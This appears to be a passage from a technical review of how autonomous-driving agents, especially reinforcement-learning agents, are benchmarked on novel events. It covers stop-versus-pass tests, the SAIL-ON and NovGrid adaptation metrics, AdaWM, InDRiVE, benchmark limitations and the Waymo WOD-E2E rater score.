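As the gap narrows, a good driver stops trying to pass before it loses the ability to pass cleanly. TFv6 came close to this. Its commitment (how often it tried to pass) crossed 50% at 2.82 metres, and its competence (how often it could pass cleanly) crossed 50% at 2.84 metres. BridgeDrive tried to pass at every width, even when the cars closed the road completely, but passed cleanly only when the gap was about 2.90 metres or wider.

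The researchers then combine passing and stopping in one measure:

decision accuracy = ½ × [P(clean pass | passable) + P(stop | blocked)]

An agent that always stops scores 0.5, and one that never stops scores at most 0.5. The table shows the agents' stops and driving scores at the four blocked widths, along with their decision accuracy averaged over this test and two tests of turning across traffic. PlanT 2.0's figures are for the first of its three trained versions.

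| Agent | Stops in 12 blocked runs | Driving score when blocked | Average decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 0 | 52.2 | 0.28 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 3 | 44.0 | 0.56 |
| TransFuser++ | 12 | 40.6 | 0.49 |
| HiP-AD | 11 | 39.2 | 0.44 |
| TFv6 | 12 | 39.1 | 0.60 |
| Extended expert | 12 | 37.8 | 0.74 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 | 36.1 | 0.26 |

SimLingo had the highest driving score at the blocked widths because it pushed past the parked cars and covered more of the route. The collision penalty lowered its score less than stopping would have. BridgeDrive also pushed past the cars but scored lowest, so the driving score does not reliably separate agents that stop from those that do not. BridgeDrive had the highest success rate on Fail2Drive's new routes of any model without a supervisor, so success on that benchmark evidently does not guarantee that a model will stop when there is no way through.

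Turning left across oncoming traffic, an ordinary manoeuvre, was harder still. The researchers identified 29 runs per agent in which the gaps between oncoming cars were too short and the agent should have waited. The expert waited in 13, TFv6 in 6 and BridgeDrive in 3, while the other learned agents never waited. Agents therefore also make poor decisions about when to stop in familiar situations.

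Another test changed the roadside object while keeping the geometry nearly constant. TFv6 passed twelve kinds of object cleanly in every run, but did not pass a vending machine in two of three runs, or a plastic chair in two of three. This suggests that the kind of object can affect whether TFv6 passes it even when there is plenty of room, though four such runs out of 42 are weak evidence. CARLA also varies between runs. Repeating one test with identical settings produced driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2 because the simulation diverged after a collision.

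None of the driving agents was trained with RL. Bulat and colleagues also applied the method to a warehouse robot and found that further training can remove a safe response. The original policy stopped at blocked gaps between stacks of cartons in all 15 runs, but passed cleanly in only 11 of 35 runs with a passable gap. After the researchers retrained the whole network on demonstrations from two other layouts, the robot passed cleanly in all 35 runs with a passable gap but drove into the cartons in all 15 runs with a blocked one.

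## Changing the world after training in NovGrid and SAIL-ON

Almost all the driving tests described so far freeze the policy before the first test drive, so they measure robustness rather than adaptation. The main exception is AdaRIP, the version of the CARNOVEL planner that asks an expert for help and trains on the answer. Researchers have built tests in grid mazes, video games and smart homes where the agent keeps learning after something changes. Two recent driving studies, AdaWM and InDRiVE, also let the agent learn more after its initial training, but their developers decide when.

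### A change without warning

The tests developed outside driving follow the same basic procedure:

1. Researchers train the agent in one environment until it performs well.
2. They test it on a series of familiar tasks, without revealing how many there will be.
3. They change the environment without warning, and the change stays in place.
4. The agent keeps learning, and the researchers record its score on every task.

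Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, called the resulting graph a novelty response curve. The score drops when the environment changes and climbs as the agent learns, so a run with several changes produces a scalloped line. Pinto, Renz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, add that the agent should return to its original state after each run, so that nothing it learned carries over to the next. After each task in their version, the agent also outputs a probability that the environment has changed.

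The change has to last so that the agent can adapt to it. For example, deer would have to keep appearing on the road, because a single deer tests robustness rather than adaptation.

### SAIL-ON's eight kinds of novelty

DARPA, the US military's research agency, supported much of this work through a programme called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). According to DARPA's page *SAIL-ON*, the programme aimed to measure and characterise novelty, build AI systems that react to it, and demonstrate them on a military task. The programme is now complete.

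SAIL-ON researchers sorted novelties into eight types. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) later defined these types formally. The driving examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the programme.

| Type | What changes | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without goals | Fallen trees lie in the road |
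| Agents | Other beings or machines with goals | Deer appear |
| Actions | What other agents do | Cars start making U-turns |
| Relations | Fixed relations between things | Cars park much closer together |
| Interactions | How things affect one another | Cars start travelling in tight convoys |
| Environments | Conditions across the whole area | Every road becomes icy |
| Goals | What other agents are trying to do | Pedestrians try to stop the car |
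| Events | Changes that no agent chose to cause | A power cut turns off the traffic lights |

The types are not listed in order of difficulty, and research groups applied their informal definitions differently. Langley suggested testing the hypothesis that agents would recover more easily from new objects than from changes in how things behave.

### Scoring detection and reaction

In *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, Holder, Eaves and colleagues applied the programme's scoring to software that infers a resident's activity from motion, door, light and temperature sensors. Each run covered 200 days. At a random point between days 30 and 50, the researchers introduced one type of change, such as visitors or a room whose sensors had stopped working. They did 90 runs for each of the eight types.

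They also kept the changes secret from the developers of the tested system until the evaluation ended. Fail2Drive lacks this protection because its new objects and routes are public.

Three measures cover detection: the share of runs in which the agent reports a change after it happens and not before, the average delay in those runs, and the share of runs with a false alarm. Ordinary accuracy measures can mislead. Pinto and colleagues point out that an agent that reports a change from the first task gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5, although it has detected nothing.

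For reaction, the evaluators compared the adaptive agent with a strong baseline agent that was not designed to handle novelty. The two main formulas are

reaction performance = A(after) / B(before)

task improvement = A(after) / [A(after) + B(after)]

where A is the adaptive agent's average score, B is the baseline's, and "before" and "after" refer to the change. A reaction performance of 1 means that the adaptive agent did as well after the change as the baseline had done before it. A task improvement of 0.5 means that the two did equally well after the change. Pinto and colleagues use the name "novelty reaction performance" for A(after) / [B(before) + A(after)], which gives 0.5 where the first formula gives 1. The two versions are therefore not comparable.

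Holder and colleagues tested OTACON, a system that estimates how unlikely each sensor reading is under a model of the old data and looks for a lasting shift. When it finds one, it retrains on readings from after the change, but only if accuracy has fallen. OTACON outperformed the baseline on all eight types of change. Neither system used RL, and the test was open-loop because their predictions didn't affect what happened in the home.

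### New rules or new situations

Molineaux and colleagues distinguish two ways to change an environment. An R-transformation changes its dynamics, the rules by which one state leads to the next. A T-transformation changes how the test generates its scenarios, including the starting conditions and how it scores performance.

If broken-down cars begin to appear just beyond blind bends, the ego vehicle's brakes still work as before, so only the scenarios have changed. If every road becomes icy, the same braking action has a different result, which is a change in dynamics. Adding deer changes both, since the simulator needs a new type of road user and the generator has to place it in the scenes.

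The driving benchmarks have mostly changed the scenarios, but MetaDrive's tests with different tyre grip changed the dynamics. *Adapting to Unseen Driving Conditions Using Context-Aware Neural Networks* (Abdulquddos, 2022) also changed the dynamics, by altering the torque and steering curves of a car in CARLA.

Molineaux and colleagues define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what any agent has experienced. This lets researchers compare agents on the same change, even if some have encountered it before.

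### NovGrid's four measures

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) applied this kind of test to deep RL. It adds sudden changes to MiniGrid, a set of small grid mazes in which an agent collects keys, opens doors and avoids lava. It comes with 11 changes in three groups. Barriers make the best solution longer (a door now needs two keys), shortcuts make it shorter (lava becomes harmless), and deltas leave its length the same (a different key opens the door).

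NovGrid has four measures:

- **Resilience** is the trained agent's score in the changed environment before it learns anything new, minus the score of an agent that acts at random there.
- **Asymptotic adaptive performance** is the score at which the agent levels off after the change, again minus the random agent's score.
- **Adaptive efficiency** is the number of steps the agent needs to level off, so lower is better.
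- **One-shot adaptive performance** is the agent's score after it has learned from a single episode in the changed environment.

As a demonstration, Balloch and colleagues trained a PPO agent in a 6 × 6 grid with two keys and one door. After 500,000 steps, or just under 2,000 episodes, the door stopped opening with one key and started opening with the other. The agent's resilience was 0.0531, which was also its score because the random agent always scored zero. After learning from one episode, it scored 0.22. After roughly 300,000 more steps, its score levelled off at about 0.8, lower than before the change.

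The agent needed more than half the length of its original training to learn to pick up a different key. It had no special method for adapting and just continued to train, so Balloch and colleagues present the result as a baseline for better methods to beat.

In the later dissertation, Balloch compared PPO with two agents that learn a model of how the world works: DreamerV2, whose model is a neural network, and WorldCloner, which learns explicit rules and uses them to simulate the changed world for practice. Both adapted to the new key faster than PPO. When lava became harmless, DreamerV2 never found the shortcut. The old route still worked, so its score did not fall and it had little incentive to explore.

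In a comparison of exploration methods, Balloch's dissertation calculates adaptive efficiency only from runs in which the agent's performance levelled off both before and after the change. A method that recovers quickly in a few runs and fails in the rest could therefore look efficient. Balloch also reports how often each method recovered, which makes such cases easier to spot.

### The measures in an invented driving example

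Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent completes 90% of its routes in a town with pedestrians but no animals. Deer then start crossing the road on every route, and the agent's success rate drops to 40%. An agent that acts at random completes 2%. After learning from one drive, the trained agent completes 41%. Its success rate levels off at 80% after 20,000 drives and averages 70% over that period.

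| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | 40 − 2 | 38 points |
| Asymptotic adaptive performance | 80 − 2 | 78 points |
| Adaptive efficiency | Drives until it levels off | 20,000 drives |
| One-shot adaptive performance | Success after learning from one drive | 41% |
| SAIL-ON reaction performance | 70 / 90 | 0.78 |
| SAIL-ON task improvement | 70 / (70 + 40) | 0.64 |

NovGrid would count steps instead of drives. The SAIL-ON figures use a frozen copy of the agent as the baseline, which scores 90% before the change and 40% after it.

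Resilience does not measure how far the score fell. An agent that completed 45% of its routes before the deer arrived and 40% afterwards would also have a resilience of 38 points, although its score fell by just 5 points. A driving benchmark should therefore also report the score before the change.

The measures also don't count the harm an agent does while it learns. An average success rate of 70% over 20,000 drives means 6,000 failures, some of them collisions with deer. Two agents could have the same adaptive efficiency and final score even if one mostly failed by stopping and the other by crashing. Counting collisions from the change until recovery would distinguish them.

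### TALONS and its plans for CARLA

The company Navatek planned to bring this kind of testing to driving with a project called TALONS. Inknowvation, a directory of US research awards, lists a 2021 award of $1,725,606 for a system that would generate novel scenarios in CARLA and measure how well driving agents coped. Navatek planned to test its own agents and other developers', and to work out how much exposure to a novelty an agent needs before it can learn from it.

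Related papers develop the theory but test it outside driving. Molineaux and colleagues use one of the project's central terms, T-transformation, and illustrate their framework with Cart-Pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. *Transforming Environments to Evaluate Agent Adaptation*, by Dannenhauer, Reifsnyder and colleagues, describes a program that generates changes automatically. Given a formal description of an environment, it can make 24 kinds of edit, such as adding an event or removing a condition for an action.

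A random change to the world is often useless as a test, so a change must meet three conditions. It must affect performance, produce observations that differ from the old ones, and allow some new policy to outperform the old best one. A deer that always leaps out too late for any car to avoid would fail the last condition.

The program generated 136 changes to a planning problem about a computer network. The experiments tested only whether each change affected a planning agent's performance, so they do not show whether an RL agent could learn from the changes. In a driving simulator, such a generator could produce events that no designer had thought of, which hand-made benchmarks cannot do. But someone would first have to describe traffic in enough detail, and the generator could combine only the elements in that description.

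### AdaWM and an hour of fine-tuning

*AdaWM* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured how well an RL agent learns a new driving task after training on another. The agent trains its policy using a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will develop. It first trained for 12 hours to turn right in moderate traffic in CARLA's Town 3, then trained for one more hour (fine-tuning) on each new task. Both figures are computing time on one graphics processor.

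When an agent does badly on a new task, either its predictions or its choice of actions may be at fault. AdaWM estimates both mismatches at each step of fine-tuning. It updates the world model if

D(model) > C × D(policy)

and the policy otherwise. Each D measures how far the model or the policy has shifted between the old task and the new one, and C is a fixed threshold. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the agent reached its goal without a collision.

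| New task | No fine-tuning | Policy only | World model only | Both in turn | AdaWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, moderate traffic | 40 | 72 | 60 | 52 | 82 |
| Right turn, dense traffic, Town 12 | 32 | 63 | 48 | 50 | 66 |
| Left turn, moderate traffic | 28 | 61 | 68 | 60 | 72 |
| Left turn, dense traffic | 35 | 61 | 63 | 58 | 70 |

The deep RL driving agent succeeded in 68% of attempts at its original right turn. Its success rate fell to 28% when it had to turn left in the same traffic, then rose to 72% after fine-tuning. NovGrid measures this kind of fall and recovery.

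All the fine-tuning methods helped a great deal, and AdaWM beat the best of the others by 3 to 10 points. Updating the world model worked better than updating the policy, even though a left turn changes the scenario and not the physics. Wang, Ye and colleagues explain that the model had to learn how other vehicles approach during a left turn.

AdaWM did better on three of the new tasks than the original agent had done on its familiar one. The first 12 hours of training had therefore probably left room for improvement, and some of the gain may come from extra driving practice in general. Training the original agent on right turns for another hour would have shown how much. The main results also don't show whether the agent could still turn right as well as before.

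The study also compares AdaWM with UniAD and VAD, which learned by imitation and succeeded in only 4% to 15% of attempts at the new tasks. Neither was fine-tuned, so these figures are weak evidence of which kind of agent adapts better.

### InDRiVE and curiosity before the task

Most driving agents learn from a reward for driving well. Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *InDRiVE*, first rewarded theirs for finding situations it could not predict. Eight small networks each predict what will happen next, and the reward is the variance among their predictions:

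r = average over i of [variance over k of sₖ(i)]

where sₖ(i) is network k's prediction for element i of the next state. RIP, the planner in CARNOVEL, uses disagreement among its models as a reason for caution. InDRiVE uses it as a reason to go and look.

The agent explored CARLA's Town 1 for 500,000 steps, or about 14 hours of driving. It then trained for 10,000 steps, about 17 minutes, with its world model fixed and a reward for either following the lane or avoiding collisions. Khanzada and Kwon compared it with RND, a different curiosity reward, and with DreamerV3, which trained on the task reward for all 510,000 steps. The table gives average success rates in percent for Town 1 / Town 2.

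| Agent | Lane following | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| InDRiVE | 97.6 / 93.7 | 96.4 / 94.8 |
| RND | 95.7 / 95.0 | 93.6 / 88.8 |
| DreamerV3 | 100 / 89.0 | 92.1 / 88.4 |

Before the 17 minutes of task training, InDRiVE already succeeded on 75.7% of drives in Town 1 and 73.2% in Town 2, so it had evidently learned much of what it needed through exploration. The task training raised its scores by about 20 points. InDRiVE kept more of its performance in the new town than DreamerV3 did, although RND followed the lane slightly better there.

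Both training stages took place in Town 1, so the Town 2 scores measure how well the agent transfers to a new town, not whether it can adapt by learning there. The task was also simple, since the agents received correctly labelled images and had no destination to navigate to. They could coast but not brake, so the collision results provide little evidence about emergencies.

### Learning from mistakes on the road

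Before the change, the NovGrid agent averaged about 250 steps per episode. At that rate, its 300,000 steps of recovery amount to about 1,200 attempts to open a door. Failed attempts are harmless in a maze, but a car that needed 1,200 encounters to learn about deer would be unacceptable, even if it eventually learned perfectly. RL also relies on trying actions with uncertain results, which near a deer might include accelerating. Langley considers RL's need for millions of runs impractical in physical settings without a simulator, and Holder and colleagues note that a driving system cannot spend a long time collecting data and retraining.

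One remedy is for the agent to practise in a learned model instead of on the road. WorldCloner, AdaWM and InDRiVE all do some of their learning this way. The agent can then practise on many imagined encounters based on a few real ones, which reduces the number of real mistakes. But the model has to represent the new event accurately. If it has learned about deer only from animals standing still, the agent won't practise for deer that leap.

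Langley proposes repairing only the part of the agent's knowledge that has failed. The agent would notice that events differ from its predictions, work out the likely cause and correct that part. After a skid, a driving agent might revise only its estimate of the road's grip. This should take far less experience than retraining a whole network, and it lowers the risk of forgetting. But it is hard when knowledge is spread across millions of network weights.

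Another option is to limit the harm directly, as the Lagrangian method in MetaDrive does. But that method adjusts its penalty only after collisions, so it cannot prevent the first collision with a deer. Asking an expert, as AdaRIP does, avoids trial and error if one is available.

After one car encounters a new event, developers can also recreate it in a simulator, retrain the policy there and send the update to every car. Any crashes during retraining then happen in simulation. Until the update arrives, the cars must rely on their existing policy.

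## How the benchmarks compare and why few test novelties

None of the driving benchmarks in the table below both tests a deep RL agent on a kind of event it has never encountered and lets it keep learning once the event appears. The third column shows whether the agents could train on that kind of event before the test.

| Benchmark | What changes | Withheld from training? | Deep RL tested? | Learning during the test? | Main metric |
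|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (2017) | Town and weather | Yes | Yes | No | Success rate |
| NoCrash (2019) | Town, weather, amount of traffic | Town and weather only | In later studies | No | Success rate |
| CARNOVEL (2020) | Kind of road | Yes, except the busy town | No | In one version, from an expert | Success rate |
| Wrong-command test (2021) | Instructions | Yes | Yes | No | Unsafe trials out of 60 |
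| MetaDrive (2021) | Road layout and traffic | Individual maps only | Yes | No | Success rate |
| Driver Dojo (2022) | Road layout and driving styles | Individual levels only | Yes | No | Share of drives completed |
| SafeBench (2022) | Timing and paths of dangerous road users | Probably in part | Yes | No | Overall score, 0 to 1 |
| nuPlan Val14 (2023) | Recorded traffic scene | No | Yes | No | Score out of 100 |
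| TorchDriveEnv (2024) | Scene and starting traffic | Test scenes only | Yes | No | Reward and collision rates |
| Bench2Drive (2024) and longest6 v2 (2025) | Place and timing of known hazards | No | Yes | No | Driving score |
| BehaviorBench (2026) | How other drivers behave | Yes, for the PPO planner | Yes | No | Score out of 100 |
| Fail2Drive (2026) | Objects, layouts, behaviour required | Yes, by its rules | No | No | Driving score and success rate |
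| SemanticPlan (2026) | People with unusual intentions | Yes | No | No | Overall score, 0 to 1 |
| HiDrive (2026) | Range of events, graphics | In part | No | No | Driving score |

Ten of the fourteen rows include deep RL agents. The other four, CARNOVEL, Fail2Drive, SemanticPlan and HiDrive, are the ones that add new kinds of road, object or event. Only the wrong-command test and BehaviorBench clearly tested an RL agent on a kind of situation withheld from its training. The wrong-command test changed the agent's instructions, and BehaviorBench changed how familiar-looking cars drove, so neither shows whether a deep RL agent would brake for a kind of obstacle it had never encountered, such as a deer.

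Scores from different rows are not comparable, even when their metrics have the same name, so *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* advises grouping methods by benchmark and metric.

### What deep RL studies in CARLA test

Most RL research in CARLA uses no novelty benchmark. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 peer-reviewed studies from IEEE and ACM that trained or tested RL policies in the simulator. It excludes work on training several agents together, so it contains little on self-play.

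Most of the studies use a few towns, particularly Towns 1 and 2, the simple maps of the 2017 experiment. The roundabouts in Town 3 and the multi-lane highways in Towns 4 to 6 appear less often. The review describes many papers as varying the weather, but elsewhere reports that evaluations mostly keep it fixed.

The review doesn't say how many studies in total test agents outside their training conditions. Its section on weather and changes of setting names ten studies and describes a clear separation between training and test conditions in four of them. One study trained its agent in mild weather and tested it in conditions such as heavy rain. Another trained in late evening and tested at noon and in hard rain, and two trained across Towns 1 to 4 and tested in Towns 5 and 6. Other sections mention more cases, such as an agent that learned to turn left at one intersection and was then tested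 at four others. Delavari and colleagues conclude that robustness to new road layouts "is rarely demonstrated".

These tests changed known factors, such as the town or the weather. The review sorts scenarios into eight categories, including roundabouts, parking and racing, but none is for events absent from training. A study in one of these categories could still include such an event, but the review does not describe one.

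The studies also measure success in many ways. Delavari and colleagues counted 95 metrics, but their table of metrics used by at least five studies lists only eleven individually. In that table, 54 studies report average reward, 44 report success rate and 11 report a driving score. Average reward is the least useful for comparison, because studies that reward different things will score the same drive differently.

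Delavari and colleagues call for standard tests that cover several towns and kinds of weather and use the same metrics. Such tests would make it much easier to compare algorithms, but they would still test held-out factors rather than novelties.

### Few objects and few kinds of driver

Researchers have documented some of the reasons novelty tests are rare. Other reasons are plausible but inferred, since nobody appears to have surveyed benchmark designers about their choices.

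The best-documented reason why few benchmarks test novelties is that simulators include few unexpected objects. Gerstenecker and colleagues observe that CARLA's standard scenarios reuse a small set of objects, and that researchers usually train agents on the same scenarios they later use to test them. Filos and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2020. Fail2Drive's developers had to release a modified version of CARLA with 17 animated animals, five altered stop signs and other new objects. They also removed a "STOP" marking from one road so that a car there would have to recognise the sign.

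The range of driving behaviour is just as limited. Distelzweig and colleagues point out that most benchmarks control the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model alone, and that RL planners often train with the same model. A planner can then learn how this one model drives and never face a driver who behaves differently. BehaviorBench offers eight kinds of traffic, but its pedestrians and cyclists only repeat their recorded movements, so they cannot step back, hesitate or run in response to the tested car.

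A new event also takes work to build, and its designers have to show that a car can handle it. Fail2Drive's tools are intended to save time by letting researchers alter scenarios without editing the underlying code. Checking that a scenario can be solved is harder to automate. Fail2Drive's expert driver needed new rules for the new scenarios, so each new kind of surprise may require more. The expert can also fail a scenario that is solvable, as when it hit a vending machine that left enough room to pass.

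Convention is probably another reason few benchmarks test novelties. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues describe Bench2Drive as the default closed-loop benchmark for agents that drive directly from sensor data. A team that wants to compare its agent with others has good reason to use it, although every hazard in it is familiar. A new benchmark starts with no scores for other agents, so a team that adopts it must also test those agents itself.

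### What publication does to a surprise

A fair comparison requires giving every agent the same test and letting other researchers inspect it. But once the test is published, developers know what the surprise is, which presumably discourages novelty tests. Fail2Drive shows how quickly a published test can lose its novelty. Within seven months, a system revised with the benchmark's help was completing nearly all of the benchmark's routes, while models without such help still showed roughly the original gap.

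A test can lose some of its value even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a team has ten versions of an agent, none of which has trained with deer, and each has a 30% chance of braking for the deer on the test route. The chance that at least one version brakes is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

If the team submits the version that braked, the benchmark records a success, but that agent may have only a 30% chance of braking for the next deer. Luck matters less over 100 routes than over one, but each time the team tests versions and chooses one, the agent fits the published events a little more closely.

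Evaluators can keep the events secret, as they did in the SAIL-ON smart-home tests, but then someone has to run every entry, and outside researchers cannot examine the failures or check whether the test is fair. Evaluators can also test only policies that finished training before the benchmark appeared. Fail2Drive first tested seven existing models, so those results are the cleanest evidence it will provide about novelty. After that, a published benchmark is still useful, but increasingly as a test of known hazards.

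### Unknown training histories and disputed answers

Designers also need to know what each agent has already seen. Fail2Drive lets entrants use models pretrained on internet images because, as Gerstenecker and colleagues explain, tracing everything in those images is impractical. They therefore included events that are unlikely to appear in real driving data. A crocodile in the road is more certain to be new to an agent than a fallen branch, but it is a less useful test of how the agent would handle the hazards a car will meet.

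It is easier to check whether an event is new to an agent trained by RL alone. All its experience comes from a simulator, whose code and settings limit the kinds of object and behaviour it can have met. Distelzweig and colleagues trained their own PPO planner, so they knew that it had driven only among copies of itself. Unknown training histories are therefore an unlikely explanation for the lack of novelty tests for pure RL agents. Checking is harder when RL follows pretraining on images and text, as it did for CLEAR.

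Even when an event is certainly new, people may disagree about the right response. Carton and colleagues accepted two responses to an impossible instruction. In Fail2Drive, the correct response to a blocked road is to wait, though a human driver might reasonably turn round. HiDrive's designers had to decide how many points a car should lose for splashing pedestrians. Familiar traffic raises such questions too, but designers can usually answer them from traffic law or normal human driving.

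None of these studies cites disagreement over the right response as a reason to avoid novelty tests, so its influence is speculative. A benchmark can also manage such disagreement by accepting several responses or by counting only outcomes that nearly everyone would call failures, such as hitting the deer.

### Average scores and rare failures

A score averaged over ordinary driving gives developers little reason to prepare for rare events. Suppose the score is the percentage of miles driven well, and rare events make up 0.03% of the miles. An agent that fails in every rare event but otherwise drives perfectly scores 99.97. Learning to handle all of these events would add only 0.03 points, and an agent that still makes ordinary mistakes could easily gain more by improving its lane changes.

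Small tests have a related weakness. If an agent passes n independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate p that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. An agent that passed all 100 of Fail2Drive's new routes could therefore still fail about 3% of similar routes. The true uncertainty is larger, because the routes cover only 17 scenario classes and are not independent. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 successful routes. By the same formula, showing that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the overall death rate on American roads, would take about 300 million miles without a death.

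Benchmarks can avoid the first problem by including many more rare events than a car would normally meet. Their averages then no longer show how often the agent would fail on real roads. An estimate of that would be

expected failures per mile = Σ fᵢ × pᵢ

where fᵢ is how often event i occurs per mile and pᵢ is the agent's chance of failing in it. A benchmark can estimate pᵢ for the events it contains. For an event nobody has thought of, both numbers are unknown.

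It still helps to report each kind of event separately, along with the worst results. In their tests of misleading instructions, Hamid and colleagues recommend route completion and the worst drop in driving score as the main measures. They found that an agent's infraction score could improve when the agent left its route early, because it had fewer chances to break a rule.

Progress also strongly influences closed-loop scores. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compared eight driving models and found that an open-loop measure of progress had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the Bench2Drive driving score, while a measure of avoiding at-fault collisions had a correlation of only 0.45. All eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision measure, so it barely distinguished them. A test that produced more collisions might have ranked them differently.

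### Varied training as an alternative

Researchers might do better to focus on more varied training. Nobody can list every surprise, and Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge that testing can never fully solve the problem of rare events. A policy trained on thousands of roads and driving styles may be better prepared than one developed around a few invented hazards. GigaFlow, which includes varied driving styles, is one example.

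The evidence for this is encouraging but limited. Policies that Sisask and colleagues trained in GigaFlow's style negotiated intersections without collisions in specially built scenarios. But they performed worse than GigaFlow on outside benchmarks, partly because they relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. The researchers list scale among the main remaining challenges, so more training might reduce the problem.

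Developers still need novelty tests to find out whether varied training has worked. GigaFlow's results among unfamiliar drivers, for example, were more convincing than its results among copies of itself. A stronger objection to novelty tests is that those built around a few bizarre events may reward preparation for those events and little else.

### Rare events from real roads

With recordings of real traffic, researchers don't have to invent unexpected events. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a Waymo dataset of 4,021 recorded 20-second segments in which something unusual happens, such as a flock of birds, a falling scooter, animals on the road or flooded streets.

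Xu and colleagues applied their search to 6.4 million miles of driving to show how rare these events are. Rules and AI models first picked out 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of that material, leaving 0.03% of the original miles. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also rated the scenes as rarer than those in other driving datasets, but this is weaker evidence because Gemini had helped find some of the scenes.

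A rare event may still be familiar to an agent from training. Waymo's dataset has 2,037 segments for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing, all drawn from the same search for unusual events. An agent can therefore practise with animals and debris before the test, though the particular animal may be new. Some cities are a held-out factor because they appear only in the test set. Waymo also withholds the correct answers for the test segments, so developers cannot simply train on them.

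WOD-E2E has a careful way of dealing with disputed answers:

1. Human raters find the earliest moment at which the event is clearly visible.
2. A prediction model proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and software reduces them to a small, varied set.
3. The raters choose three paths, at least one of which must be a good response.
4. They score each path from 0 to 10, taking off 2 points for a safety, legal or reaction-time fault and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency.

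The tested model then proposes its own path. For each rated path, the benchmark calculates

score = s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

where s is the raters' score and d is the distance between the two paths, divided by the distance allowed. At normal speeds the model may be 4 metres too far forward or back after three seconds, and 7.2 metres after five. The limits to either side are 1 metre and 1.8 metres. The benchmark uses the rated path that gives the highest score, averages the results at three and five seconds, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

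This Rater Feedback Score gives credit to several good responses, but it can also give a high score to a dangerous one. Suppose the best-rated path stops just short of a deer and scores 10. A model plans to stop 6 metres further on, where it would hit the deer. At three seconds, d is 1.5, so the score is about 3.2. At five seconds, 6 metres is within the limit, so the score is 10. The average is 6.6, above the 6 that the raters require of an acceptable path. The minimum of 4 also raises the scores of complete failures.

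RL has done well on this measure. Poutine, which used the Rater Feedback Score as its reward, scored 7.99. HMVLM, which had no RL stage, scored 7.74, and AutoVLA, whose reward was based on distance from the recorded path, scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues conclude that RL works best when its reward matches the test. The three models also differed in their training data and in how they reasoned about a scene, so the scores don't isolate the effect of RL. Training on fixed recordings also differs from learning to drive by trial and error, because the model never has to deal with the results of its choices.

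The test has the same limitation. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that open-loop tests cannot measure how errors build up, how road users respond to one another or whether a car recovers from a mistake. A model may choose a sensible path when the deer first appears but fail to adjust when it turns back. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that simulating the cameras realistically would have required too much computation.

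The Rater Feedback Score may predict closed-loop driving better than the older distance measures because it accepts more than one path, but *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* did not include it.

*DriveE2E* (2025) replays real traffic inside a simulator while the tested agent drives freely. Its events come from real roads, and the agent's mistakes affect the rest of its drive. But the other cars repeat their recorded movements, so a car behind the agent cannot react when the agent brakes.
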